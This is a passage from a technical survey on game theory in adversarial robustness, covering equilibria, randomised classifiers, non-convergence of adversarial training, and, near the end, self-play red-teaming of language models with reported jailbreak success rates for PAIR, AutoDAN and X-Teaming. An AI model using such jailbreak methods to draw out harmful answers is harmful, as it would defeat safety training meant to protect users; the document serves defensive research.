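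By the same reasoning, if the attack in an exact equilibrium of the unpenalised game is a rule, that equilibrium is a $\lambda$-approximate equilibrium under the mass penalty. The defender cannot gain by deviating because the penalty is the same for all regions, and the attacker can gain at most $\lambda$ because the penalty is always between 0 and $\lambda$. Under the norm penalty, the tolerance is at most $\lambda\varepsilon$ because no point moves further than $\varepsilon$.

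Pydi and Jog's existence theorem is therefore compatible with Pinot and colleagues' non-existence theorem. In the normal example, any positive $\lambda$ removes the exact equilibrium but leaves an approximate one with a tolerance below $\lambda$. This bound is weak when $\lambda$ is close to 1, because error rates never exceed 1.

### Randomising against a penalised attacker

Pinot and colleagues also prove that, for any deterministic classifier, some randomised classifier has a lower worst-case loss against a penalised attacker. The defender mixes the original classifier with one that is optimal against the attack on it. Under the mass penalty, the original must have a probability above both $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. (The proof again needs a strip, so it does not cover constant classifiers.)

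The normal example shows why this works. For any region $A$, a point that is already an error adds 1 to the loss and a point that the attacker can flip adds $1-\lambda$. The worst-case loss is therefore

$$\lambda R_0(A)+(1-\lambda)R_\varepsilon(A),$$

where $R_0$ is the ordinary error rate. The region $(0,\infty)$ minimises both terms, so it is the best deterministic classifier. With $\lambda=1/2$, its worst-case loss is 0.234.

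Now suppose the defender flips a fair coin to place the boundary at −0.25 or +0.25. These boundaries are 0.5 apart, so no attack can move a point across both, except for points exactly at a boundary. Any other move raises the probability of an error by at most 1/2 and carries a penalty of 1/2. The attacker therefore cannot gain by moving points, and the worst-case loss is the ordinary error rate of the mixture, 0.166.

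| | Boundary at 0 | Coin flip between −0.25 and +0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.159 | 0.166 |
| Attack without a penalty | 0.309 | 0.314 |
| Attack with mass penalty, $\lambda=1/2$ | 0.234 | 0.166 |

The coin flip helps only when there is a penalty. Without one, some deterministic classifier does at least as well as any mixture, by the threshold argument from the previous section. That argument fails with a penalty because the attacker incurs the full penalty for a move that succeeds only half the time.

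A game without an equilibrium can still have zero duality gap, because a player may have no optimal strategy, as with the loss $e^{-w}$ in an earlier example. The non-existence theorem of Pinot and colleagues therefore does not imply their conclusion that the duality gap is always positive. The gap is positive in the normal example with $\lambda=1/2$, however. The coin flip limits the loss to 0.166 against every attack, so the lower value is at most 0.166, while the upper value is 0.234. Letting the attacker randomise would not close this gap.

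They also conclude that no deterministic defence can withstand every attack, because whenever the defender adapts to one attack, another works. This is true in the sense that neither player can settle on a pure strategy. Deterministic classifiers can still differ in their worst-case loss, and here the boundary at 0 has the lowest, although it is not part of any equilibrium.

### Two classifiers and three points

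Restricting the defender can remove a pure equilibrium even when attacks carry no penalty. In the earlier example from Meunier and colleagues, half of the data are class 0 points at 0, the other half are class 1 points split equally between −1 and +1, and the budget is 1. The defender has two classifiers, one that assigns class 1 only to inputs below −1/2 and one that assigns it only to inputs above 1/2.

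Each classifier has an adversarial risk of 1, so the pure upper value is 1. The value in mixed strategies is 3/4, and the attack that splits the class 0 points evenly guarantees at least this risk against every classifier. The pure lower value is therefore also 3/4, and the pure gap is 1/4.

The defender closes this gap by flipping a fair coin between the classifiers. If splitting the mass at a point counts as a pure strategy for the attacker, the coin flip and the split attack form an equilibrium in which only the defender randomises. If the attacker's pure strategies are instead rules, all the class 0 points must move together, and the defender can then use the classifier that labels them correctly, for a loss of 1/2.

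If the defender may choose any decision region, there is a pure equilibrium with a value of 1/2. The defender gives every input the label 0, and the attacker moves all the data to the point 0. That point then has equal amounts of both classes, so every region misclassifies half of the data. The constant classifier misclassifies at most half under any attack. Because this attack is a rule, the result holds whichever kind of attacker the defender faces.

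| The defender may choose | Upper value | Lower value, attacker picks distributions | Lower value, attacker picks rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the two classifiers | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| A mixture of the two | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Any decision region | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Adding the constant classifier to the original two would have been enough.

### A minimax theorem for mixtures of classifiers

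Meunier and colleagues prove that the gap always closes if the defender may randomise over the available classifiers and the attacker chooses whole distributions. They allow any finite number of labels and make these assumptions:

- The inputs form a complete separable metric space whose closed balls are compact, as in Euclidean space.
- The classifiers' parameters also form a complete separable metric space, which need not be compact.
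- The loss is measurable and lies between 0 and some bound $M$.
- For each classifier, the loss is upper semicontinuous in the input.

The 0-1 loss satisfies the last condition for two-class neural networks with continuous activation functions, provided that a score of exactly 0 counts as an error. The set of inputs that cause an error is then closed.

The proof applies Fan's theorem with the players' roles swapped, so it needs compactness only on the attacker's side. The attacker's set is compact because attacks can move the data only a limited distance. Nearly all the data lie in some compact set, and after any attack the same share lies within $\varepsilon$ of that set. The enlarged set is also compact because closed balls are compact. A sequence of attacks therefore cannot push mass off to infinity, and some subsequence converges to an attack within the budget. With upper semicontinuity,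 this compactness gives the attacker an optimal strategy, as in the earlier discussion of one-sided equilibria.

No similar result holds for the defender. The theorem guarantees an optimal mixture if the parameter set is compact and the loss is lower semicontinuous in the parameters, but the 0-1 loss is often not lower semicontinuous. Suppose the budget is 1, half the data have class 1 and are at 0, and the other half have class 0 and are spread evenly over the interval from 2 to 3. The classifier with parameter $\theta$ labels inputs below $\theta$ as 1 and inputs above $\theta$ as 0, and an input at $\theta$ counts as an error. Let $\theta$ range over the compact interval $[1,2]$.

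The attacker can move the class 1 points as far as 1 and every class 0 point left by 1. The adversarial risk is then $(\theta-1)/2$ if $\theta>1$, but it jumps to 1/2 at $\theta=1$. The defender can therefore make the risk arbitrarily close to 0, but not equal to 0. Mixing over $\theta$ does not help, because this one attack causes a positive loss against every $\theta$. The game has value 0 and approximate equilibria for every tolerance, but no exact equilibrium.

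With finitely many classifiers, the worst-case loss is a continuous function of the probabilities assigned to them, so an optimal mixture exists. The game then has an exact equilibrium.

Randomising never helps the defender against a fixed attack, so it leaves the lower value unchanged. By the theorem, the mixed value equals this lower value. *The most that randomising can reduce the defender's worst-case loss is therefore the duality gap of the game without randomising*, which is 1/4 in the three-point example.

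### Learning a mixture

Meunier and colleagues give two algorithms for finding the best probabilities for a fixed list of $L$ classifiers. The first starts with equal probabilities and repeats three steps:

1. Find an attack that is as damaging as possible against the current mixture.
2. Measure each classifier's loss under that attack.
3. Lower each classifier's probability in proportion to its loss, then move to the nearest valid set of probabilities.

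After $T$ rounds, the best mixture found has a worst-case loss on the training data within

$$2\eta+\frac{2M\sqrt L}{\sqrt T}$$

of the optimum, where $\eta$ is the error in step 2 from using an imperfect attack. For ten classifiers, the 0-1 loss and perfect attacks, guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.01 takes 400,000 rounds. Finding the worst attack on a mixture is also usually NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

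The second algorithm avoids this search by sampling random perturbations and replacing the largest loss with a smooth average that gives large losses more weight. This problem is smooth and convex, so the optimisation error falls in proportion to $1/T^2$. However, the sampling error bound contains the factor $e^{M/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls the smoothing. At $M=1$ and $\tau=0.1$ this factor is about 22,000, so a close approximation to the true maximum may need very many samples.

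They first tested the algorithms on points in the plane. Class −1 was normally distributed around the origin, and class 1 was split equally between normal distributions around (−3, 0) and (3, 0), like a blurred version of the three-point example. They drew 1,000 training points and generated ten random linear classifiers with a training error below 0.4. To simulate an attack, they tried 1,000 random perturbations of each point and kept the worst. The best mixture had a strictly lower adversarial risk than the best single classifier when the budget was above 2. This comparison covers only the ten linear classifiers, and by the threshold argument, some non-linear region would do at least as well as the mixture.

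For CIFAR-10, they trained mixtures of up to four ResNet18 networks with an attack budget of 8/255. Training alternated between updating a randomly chosen network on images altered to fool the current mixture and updating the mixture's probabilities. The mixtures were more than one percentage point more accurate under attack than a single adversarially trained network, and no less accurate on unaltered images. Training took about four times as long for two networks and twelve times as long for four. They ran each setup twice, kept the better run, and say that it is hard to draw precise conclusions. A gain of this size is weak evidence that randomising itself helps, because the mixtures also had more parameters and more training.

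### When a deterministic classifier is enough

In *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) aim to reconcile these results. They start with a set of deterministic classifiers and ask when a mixture of them beats the best single one.

The answer depends on whether a single perturbation can fool several classifiers at once. At each data point, take the probability that the defender draws a classifier that the attacker could fool if the attacker knew which one it was. Then subtract the highest probability of an error that any single perturbation achieves. The difference is the *matching penny gap*, named after a game much like the guarding game. The mixture's adversarial risk is

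$$\text{average risk of its classifiers}-\text{average matching penny gap}.$$

In the three-point example, the attacker can fool either classifier at position 0 but not both at once, so the matching penny gap there is $1-\frac12=\frac12$. The gap is zero at −1 and +1, because the attacker can fool both classifiers by moving a class 1 point to 0. Half of the data are at 0, so the average gap is $\frac14$ and the mixture's risk is $1-\frac14=\frac34$.

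A mixture beats the best single classifier exactly when its average matching penny gap is larger than the difference between the average risk of its classifiers and the lowest risk available. Two of the paper's examples show the extremes:

- All the data are at 0 with class 1, and each available classifier is linear with a boundary that touches the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around 0 at one point. The attacker can fool any one classifier by moving the data to that point, so each has a risk of 1. If the defender draws a direction uniformly, any single perturbation fools the drawn classifier with probability 0, so the mixture has a risk of 0.
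- The decision regions are all expansions of one region by different distances, so their boundaries are parallel. For a given data point, one perturbation then fools every classifier that the attacker can fool at all. The gap is zero and randomising never helps.

In the first example, a constant classifier that always answers 1 also has a risk of 0, but it is not among the available ones. By the threshold argument, which the paper also proves, every two-class mixture has a deterministic replacement that does at least as well. The paper identifies what these replacements look like:

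- *For a random choice among finitely many classifiers*, the replacement is a weighted vote. With three equally likely classifiers, the candidates label an input 1 if at least one, at least two, or all three of them do.
- *For a classifier that adds random noise to its input*, the replacement is a form of randomised smoothing. It labels an input 1 if the noisy classifier would do so with probability above some threshold, which need not be 1/2.

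It follows that *randomising over finitely many two-class classifiers never helps if their decision regions are closed under union and intersection*. The set of all measurable regions has this property, which is why Pydi and Jog could find deterministic optima. Linear classifiers don't have it, because the intersection of two half-planes is usually not a half-plane. In another of the paper's examples, with four data points in the plane, the best linear classifier has risk 1/3 and the best mixture of linear classifiers has risk 1/4. Either the union or the intersection of the two decision regions in that mixture must have risk at most 1/4.

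The replacement may be harder to use than the mixture, because a vote among ten networks has to run all ten on every input, while a random choice runs only one. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives another way to remove randomness from classifiers that add noise. The defender draws a list of noise values once and uses the same list for every input. If the list's length grows with the logarithm of the number of attacks considered, the resulting deterministic classifier has, with high probability, an adversarial loss close to the original's.

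#### Mixing two networks

For two classifiers with adversarial risks $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, give a complete answer. Let $P$ be the proportion of data points at which the attacker can fool either classifier but not both with one perturbation. Mixing helps if and only if $P>|\eta_1-\eta_2|$. The best mixture is then always a fair coin flip, and its risk is

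$$\tfrac12(\eta_1+\eta_2-P).$$

The three-point example has $\eta_1=\eta_2=1$ and $P=\frac12$, which gives 3/4 again. The result holds for any number of classes. It also implies that the risk of a mixture of two classifiers is at least half the larger of their individual risks, unless one classifier alone already does better.

This result casts doubt on an experiment by Pinot and colleagues with CIFAR10. They trained one network adversarially and a second in the ordinary way on images altered to fool the first, then used the second for 20% of predictions. They reported 55% accuracy under attack, compared with 46% for the first network alone and 42% for a separate adversarially trained network. The attack in this test was not penalised, so their theorem about penalised attackers did not cover it.

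Dbouk and Shanbhag note that the second network in such a mixture has an adversarial risk of 1. If the first has a risk of 0.54, mixing can help only if $P$ is above 0.46. This requires the attacker to be unable to fool both networks at once on at least 85% of the images where the first is vulnerable, which is unlikely because attacks often transfer between networks. Even if it were true, the best mixture would be an even split rather than 80 to 20. Stronger attacks broke this defence in 2022.

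Dbouk and Shanbhag still see a use for randomised ensembles, which is to save computation. They designed a method of training these ensembles to match the robustness of deterministic ones with a fraction of the computing, since only one network runs on each input. This does not conflict with the theorem that a deterministic vote can do as well.

#### What the attacker may know

All these results assume that the attacker knows the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw, and gets one attempt per input. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues mention other work in which an attacker can try repeatedly and needs only one success. In the three-point example, an attack on a class 0 point succeeds against the coin flip half the time. If the defender flips again at every attempt, five attempts produce at least one error with probability 31/32, and the overall risk rises from 0.75 to 0.98, while the constant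 classifier's risk stays at 1/2. A defender could avoid this increase by always giving the same answer to the same input, but then the attacker might learn the answers and choose perturbations to match.

### Why more classes change the answer

With three or more classes, the defender may need to randomize even when free to choose any classifier, as the earlier triangle example showed. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) studies when this happens for data concentrated on separate points, and relates the problem to *set packing*, the problem of selecting as much as possible without selecting anything that conflicts.

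Two data points conflict if they have different labels and the attacker can move both to the same position. A deterministic classifier can protect a set of points only if no two of them conflict. A randomised classifier can protect each point with some probability, as long as the probabilities sum to at most 1 over any set of differently labelled points that the attacker can move to the same position. The best randomised classifier therefore solves a fractional version of the packing problem.

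For example, suppose five equally common classes sit at the corners of a regular pentagon, and the attacker can move points from two corners to the same place only if the corners are neighbours. A deterministic classifier can protect at most two corners, because any three include a neighbouring pair, so its error rate is at least 3/5. A randomised classifier can protect every corner with probability 1/2, which gives an error rate of 1/2.

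With two classes, every conflict is between a class 0 point and a class 1 point, so the conflict graph is *bipartite*. In such graphs, the whole and fractional packing problems have the same optimum, and loops of three or five conflicts, as in the triangle and the pentagon, cannot occur.

Randomising does not always help when there are more than two classes. The paper identifies three structural conditions on the data that are necessary for it to help. For instance, if the attacker cannot move points from two different classes to the same point, a deterministic classifier already has an adversarial risk of zero. The paper also constructs data sets on which randomising significantly lowers the optimal risk.

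## Whether adversarial training reaches an equilibrium

Adversarial training alternates between attacking the current classifier and refitting it to the attacked data. This can go on forever without reaching an equilibrium, even in a game that has a pure one. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) prove this for linear classifiers in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*.

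### A linear game

In their game, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and each input $x$ has $d$ features. Given the label, the features are independent and feature $i$ has mean $y\mu_i$. The defender chooses a weight vector $w$ and predicts the sign of $w^\top x$. The attacker chooses a rule $\delta(x,y)$ that shifts each feature by at most $\varepsilon$. The payoff is

$$L(w,\delta)=\mathbb E\big[\max\big(0,\;1-y\,w^\top(x+\delta(x,y))\big)\big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2,\qquad\lambda>0.$$

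The first term is the *hinge loss*, which is zero when the score $w^\top x$ has the correct sign and a size of at least 1, and otherwise grows linearly. The second term penalises large weights.

A feature is *non-robust* if $|\mu_i|\le\varepsilon$, so the attacker can move its class means to or past 0. For any $w$, the attacker has a best response that shifts each feature $i$ by $-y\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. This attack depends only on the label and the signs of the weights, so it shifts all points of a class by the same vector.

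The payoff is convex in both $w$ and $\delta$, but Sion's theorem requires it to be quasi-concave in $\delta$. If the attacker instead chose distributions of altered data, the payoff would be linear in the attack and Fan's theorem would give a zero duality gap. Balcan and colleagues prove the stronger result that the attacker has an optimal strategy that is a single rule.

### One feature

Suppose there is one feature, equal to 0.3 for every input of class $+1$ and $-0.3$ for every input of class $-1$, with $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\lambda=1$. Suppose also that the attack moves class $+1$ to $m$ and class $-1$ to $-m$, where $m$ can be anything from $-0.2$ to $0.8$. The loss is $1-wm+w^2/2$ when $wm\le1$, and the defender's best response is $w=m$.

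Suppose the defender first trains on unaltered data, and the players then take turns to play best responses:

| Data the defender trains on | Attacked mean $m$ | New weight $w$ | Loss on those data | Worst-case loss of $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.955 | 1.105 |
| First attack | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.98 | 1.18 |
| Second attack | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 1.48 |
| Third attack | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.98 | 1.18 |

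When the defender's weight is positive, the attacker moves the mean of class $+1$ down to −0.2, and the defender then learns a negative weight. The attacker responds by moving the mean up to 0.8, the defender learns a positive weight again, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Both weights in the cycle have a higher worst-case loss than the weight learned from unaltered data.

The game nevertheless has a pure equilibrium, in which the attacker moves both classes to 0 and the defender chooses $w=0$. The loss under this attack is $1+w^2/2$, so $w=0$ is the only best response. Every attack gives a loss of 1 when $w=0$, so the attacker cannot gain by switching either. This classifier is useless, but no classifier could separate the classes under this attack, because it makes them identical.

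Training would not stay at this equilibrium even if it started there. When $w=0$, the formula for the worst-case shift gives no shift, so the defender trains on unaltered data, chooses $w=0.3$, and the cycle begins. The equilibrium requires the attacker to choose, among equally damaging attacks, one that gives the defender no reason to change $w$.

### Existence, uniqueness and non-convergence

Balcan and colleagues prove three results about equilibria for any number of features, assuming only that the means are symmetric and that the features are independent given the label.

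- *A pure equilibrium exists.* The attacker shifts each robust feature by $\varepsilon$ towards the other class and each non-robust feature by exactly its mean. The non-robust features then have mean 0 in both classes, so the defender's best response gives them zero weight. The attacker's choice on those features no longer affects the loss, so the attack is a best response too.
- *Every equilibrium gives zero weight to all non-robust features.*
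- *The defender's equilibrium weights are unique.* If $u$ and $v$ both belong to equilibria, they are interchangeable, so both are best responses to the same attack. The penalty makes the loss strictly convex in $w$, so there is only one best response.

The attack need not be unique. In the one-feature game, moving both classes to 0.2 works as well as moving both to 0, because the loss is again $1+w^2/2$ when $|w| \le 5$.

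Their non-convergence theorem needs more assumptions. Both labels are equally likely. The first feature equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. The other features have positive means $\mu_j<\varepsilon/2$ and standard deviations of at most $\sigma$, where $\sigma\ge1$. Let $\rho$ be the square root of the sum of the squared $\mu_j$. If

$$p<1-\frac{\sigma}{2\rho}-\frac{\lambda}{4\rho^2}-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\lambda}},$$

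then the weights produced by alternating best responses never converge. For example, with 10,000 weak features of mean 0.1, $\varepsilon=0.3$, $\sigma=1$ and $\lambda=20$, the theorem covers every $p$ below about 0.74.

The proof shows that a nonzero weight on a non-robust feature never keeps its sign in the next round. The weights therefore change in each round by at least the size of the weights on non-robust features. Under the condition above, these features are informative in combination, so together they hold at least a fixed share of the total squared weight in every round. Because that total cannot shrink to zero, the changes cannot shrink to zero either.

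### Experiments, and the number of gradient steps

Balcan and colleagues compared adversarial training with a method that minimises the worst-case loss directly. They first used artificial data with 2,000 weak features, each with mean and standard deviation 0.01, and one strong feature that was correct 70% of the time. They used 10,000 training points, 1,000 test points and a perturbation budget of 0.02. They counted a test point as robust if its distance from the decision boundary exceeded the budget.

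| | Accuracy on unaltered data | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 100% | 0% |
| Direct minimisation | 70% | 70% |

Adversarial training used the weak features, which identify the class almost perfectly without an attack, and the model's weights kept fluctuating. These data do not satisfy the non-convergence theorem's condition for any $\lambda$, even in the more general form in the paper's appendix. Non-convergence therefore seems to occur in more cases than the theorem covers.

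The second experiment used linear classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones, with 8,000 training and 1,500 test images. Each of the 50 training rounds had a new attack and five gradient steps. With a budget of 64/255, robust accuracy after ten rounds was about 20% for adversarial training and 80% for direct minimisation. With a budget of 96/255, the figures were 0% and about 50%, and at 128/255 both methods fell to 0%.

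With only one gradient step per attack, the two methods had similar robust accuracy. A second step lowered the accuracy of adversarial training by about 10%, and a third brought the total drop to almost 20%. For a linear classifier, the two methods do essentially the same calculation when there is only one step, which explains the similarity that Balcan and colleagues call surprising. The gradient of the loss under the worst attack on the current weights is also a gradient of the worst-case loss at those weights, except where that loss has a kink. The methods differ only when the defender takes further steps against an attack computed for older weights.

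In the one-feature game, a gradient step of size 0.1 after each attack changes a positive weight $w$ to $0.9w-0.02$ and a negative one to $0.9w+0.08$. The weight soon settles into the range from −0.02 to 0.08, and smaller steps narrow this range. With full best responses instead of gradient steps, the weight keeps jumping between −0.2 and 0.8.

The procedure of Mądry and colleagues computes new perturbations for each batch before it updates the network, so it is closer to the one-step version than to alternating best responses. The theorem does not show that this procedure fails to converge. It also does not guarantee convergence, because a network's loss is not convex in its weights and the search for perturbations is imperfect.

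### Solving the inner maximum exactly

The direct method works because the worst attack on a linear classifier has a formula. Substituting it into the payoff leaves an ordinary minimisation problem:

$$\min_w\;\mathbb E\big[\max\big(0,\;1-y\,w^\top x+\varepsilon\|w\|_1\big)\big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2,$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. This objective is convex, so standard methods find its minimum without cycling. In the one-feature game it is $1-0.3w+0.5|w|+w^2/2$ near 0, which is smallest at $w=0$.

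Balcan and colleagues prove that any solution gives non-robust features zero weight. An equilibrium exists and only one $w$ minimises the worst-case loss, so by the equivalence theorem the solution is the defender's equilibrium strategy. The method does not produce the attacker's equilibrium strategy, because the worst attack on the final weights may leave some non-robust features unshifted. Neural networks have no comparable formula for the worst attack, and Balcan and colleagues leave them to future work.

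### Averaging no-regret play

In another method with a guarantee, both players learn from the whole history of play. Suppose the defender plays $a_t$ and the attacker plays $b_t$ in each of $T$ rounds. The defender's *regret* $R_A$ is the total loss minus what the best fixed strategy would have incurred against the same attacks. The attacker's regret $R_B$ is the extra total loss that the best fixed attack would have caused against the same defenses. A method is *no-regret* if its regret per round tends to zero.

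Suppose the payoff is convex in the defender's strategy and concave in the attacker's, and let $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ be the averages of the strategies played. Then

$$\sup_bL(\bar a,b)\le\sup_b\frac1T\sum_tL(a_t,b)=\frac1T\sum_tL(a_t,b_t)+\frac{R_B}{T}.$$

The inequality follows from convexity, and the equality is the definition of regret. The same argument for the attacker gives $\inf_aL(a,\bar b)\ge\frac1T\sum_tL(a_t,b_t)-R_A/T$. Subtracting the two bounds shows that *the Nash gap of the average pair is at most $(R_A+R_B)/T$*, so it tends to zero. The strategies played in individual rounds may still cycle. Balcan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Panayotis Mertikopoulos and colleagues that shows this for a widely used family of no-regret methods.

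Averaging the strategies a procedure plays does not always give an equilibrium. In the one-feature game, the cycle's average weight and average attacked mean are both 0.3, the same pair that ordinary training on unaltered data gives. The theorem does not apply because the defender's regret does not shrink. When each attack responds to the current weight, the defender's losses are 1.48 and 1.18, which average 1.33. Against the same attacks, a constant weight of 0.3 would have given an average loss of 0.955.

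Suppose the defender instead plays a best response to the average of all attacks so far. Starting from 0.3, the next weights are −0.2, 0.3, 0.13, 0.05 and 0. Later weights may move away from 0, but after $t$ attacks the weight is at most $0.8/t$ in absolute value. In the long run, the attacker moves the mean to −0.2 in four out of five rounds and to 0.8 in the rest, which averages to the equilibrium mean of 0. The individual weights also converge here, because the penalty makes the defender's loss strictly convex.

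This method is harder to use with neural networks. Averaging the weights of several networks can produce a useless one, as the earlier example with opposite signs showed. The defender would instead have to keep the network from every round and pick one at random for each input, so the guarantee would apply to a mixed strategy. It is also hard to guarantee low regret when the loss is not convex, because gradient descent may stop far from the best network for the attacks seen so far.

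### Finite tables of attacks and defences

If both players choose from a finite list, one can measure every defence against every attack and find a mixed equilibrium by linear programming. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues, 2022) does this for image classifiers. It tests nine single defences on CIFAR-10 against attacks with a budget of 0.031. Under the strongest attack on each defence, accuracy ranged from 0% to 52%.

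Attacks aimed at one defence succeeded against the others only 21.62% of the time on average, which suggested that choosing among defences at random would help. Rathbun and colleagues report that their combined defence increased robustness by 37.3% on CIFAR-10 and 45.65% on Tiny ImageNet, compared with the single-model defences they tested.

The linear program has one constraint for each listed attack, so its solution says nothing about attacks that are not on the list. Suppose the table of error rates contains only attacks $b_1$ and $b_2$:

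| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | Unlisted attack $b_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First defence | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Second defence | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The program mixes the defences equally and returns a value of 0.55. But $b_3$, which is designed to fool both defences at once, raises the error rate to 0.8. Rathbun and colleagues know of this danger and developed attacks on several defences at once for their framework. These cover more of the possible attacks, but a stronger one could still exist. Leaving out a defence does less harm, because it means only that the defender could have done better.

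One remedy is to search for the best attack on the current mixture, add it to the table and solve the game again. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) takes a related approach with populations of attacking and defending language models, and claims that its method is guaranteed to converge to an approximate equilibrium. Any such equilibrium is mixed over the population. It holds against attackers outside the population only if the search for new attacks comes close to the best one, and failing to find a better attack does not prove that none exists.

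### Equilibrium claims for self-play

Recent projects train models in contests between an attacker and a defender, and justify this training with equilibrium theorems. In *self-play*, copies or versions of one model play both sides.

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang et al., 2025), one language model both writes prompts meant to draw out harmful answers and responds to them. *MAGIC* (Wen, He et al., 2026) uses a separate model for each role. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) trains a driving policy in simulated traffic that learns to make the policy fail. In *DUEL* (Qiu, Zeng et al., 2026), one model writes a true claim and a slightly altered false claim about an image, and another judges each claim.

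| Work | What the theorem states | Pure or mixed | Main assumptions | Training shown to reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Answers are safe at any equilibrium | Proof covers one fixed answer per prompt | Refusing never scores below 0 | No |
| Wen and colleagues | Answers are safe at any subgame-perfect equilibrium | Either | Every prompt has a safe fallback answer | No |
| *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization* | Idealised updates converge to a unique equilibrium | Attacker mixes over traffic movements | Exact optimisation; penalty for unnatural traffic | No |
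| Qiu and colleagues | An equilibrium exists | Mixed over network weights | Compact sets, continuous payoff | No |

#### Safe answers at equilibrium

In Liu and colleagues' game, a judge model scores each answer. Unsafe answers score −1 and safe ones at least 0. If the defender answered some prompt unsafely, the attacker could always send that prompt and keep the score at −1. The defender could get at least 0 by refusing every prompt, so a defender that answers any prompt unsafely is not playing an equilibrium strategy.

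This argument works for a defender who always gives the same answer to the same prompt. But language models usually sample their answers at random, and then an equilibrium can include unsafe ones. Suppose the defender scores 0.5 on prompt 1, which is the best possible score there. On prompt 2 it gives an unsafe answer with probability 0.1 and otherwise scores 1, for an average of 0.8. If the attacker always sends prompt 1, it gains nothing by switching to prompt 2, and the defender gains nothing by improving its answers to prompt 2, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

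Wen and colleagues avoid this problem with *subgame-perfect* equilibrium, which requires the defender to respond optimally to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Every answer the defender uses must then score at least as well as the safe fallback. This proof does not depend on the attacker. It shows that a defender who gives a best-scoring answer to every prompt is safe according to the scoring rule, but it does not show whether training against an attacker produces such a defender.

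These games have a pure equilibrium, for the same reason chess does, if the score depends only on the prompt and the answer, both have bounded length, and the defender can choose any answer to each prompt. The defender plans a best answer to each prompt, and the attacker sends the prompt whose best answer scores lowest. But a network of limited size may be unable to carry out the defender's plan.

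The scoring rules in training also differ from those in the theorems. In both papers, training rewards harmless answers and also penalises refusing harmless requests. If the two rewards are the same size, a harmful answer to a harmless request scores 0 in total, which counts as safe in the theorems. The penalty for harm has to be larger to prevent this.

Both papers add rewards that are not zero-sum, such as one for following the required format. Liu and colleagues treat these as approximations to constraints on the players and say that their theorem still holds unchanged. But one constraint is that the defender must not refuse harmless requests. The proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, which this constraint rules out. The proof would need another defender that meets the constraints and is always safe.

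#### What training achieved

Liu and colleagues state that their theorem does not guarantee convergence, and their results show that attacks still work after training. The table gives attack success rates for Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model they trained. PAIR and AutoDAN search for a single successful prompt, and X-Teaming plans an attack over several turns of conversation.

| Attack | Before self-play | After self-play |
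|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 21.8% | 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 17.0% | 10.5% |
| X-Teaming | 76% | 66% |

During training, the defender's answers became harmless almost 100% of the time against its own attacker. This did not mean that other attackers had nothing to gain. (The tests used different judges from the one in training, so some of these successes may reflect disagreements between judges.)

Self-play still reduced harmful answers. On one set of adversarial prompts, the self-play model gave them 37% of the time, compared with 51% for a version trained on a fixed set of attacks and 74% for the original model. The evidence supports training against an adaptive attacker, whether or not the two sides approach an equilibrium.

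Wen and colleagues say that finding an exact equilibrium is generally intractable for language models, and they approximate one by updating each player for several steps while the other stays fixed. Balcan and colleagues' experiment with digits suggests that updating one player for many steps at a time could cause problems, although the experiment used a linear classifier, which may be a poor guide to language models.

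*GPT-Red* (2026) trains an attacker against several different defenders at once, and reports stable training and improved robustness in held-out tests. Training against several opponents makes it harder for the attacker to specialise in one opponent's weaknesses. But success rates measure only how the current players do against each other, and can stay stable while the players keep changing strategy.

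#### Driving policies

The theorem in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization* is the only one of the four about convergence. The attacker controls other vehicles and pays a penalty for making traffic unlike recorded traffic. If $J$ is the driving policy's total reward, the attacker's best response gives each traffic movement a probability proportional to

$$\text{(its probability in ordinary traffic)}\times e^{-J/\tau},$$

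where $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. For example, suppose a harmless movement has probability 0.9 in ordinary traffic and leaves the policy with a reward of 1, while a dangerous one has probability 0.1 and leaves it with 0. At $\tau=0.5$ the attacker chooses the dangerous movement 45% of the time, and at $\tau=0.1$ almost always. The equilibrium therefore depends on $\tau$ and is not an equilibrium of the game without the penalty.

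The convergence proof shows that each idealised update brings the players closer to the solution by at least a fixed factor, which rules out cycling. The proof assumes exact optimisation in every round, but in practice the attacker chooses from a limited set of candidate movements and estimates their effect with a simple formula. In a test with 12,800 simulated drives, the driving policy's average reward was 29.9 under the movements the attacker chose and would have been 27.6 under the most damaging candidates.

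The trained policies crashed in 24.0% of test scenarios on average, compared with 27.9% for an earlier adversarial method and 32.0% for policies trained only on recorded traffic. These averages cover six learning algorithms and five test environments, with five random seeds per algorithm. They are good evidence that the method improves driving in simulation, but they do not measure how much a better attacker could gain.

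#### An existence theorem used as a claim of stability

Qiu and colleagues apply Glicksberg's theorem to the networks' weights. The theorem gives an equilibrium in which each player may randomise over many networks, but their training produces only one network for each role. They also conclude that the max-min and min-max over single networks are equal. This does not follow, as the earlier game with loss $(a-b)^2$ shows.

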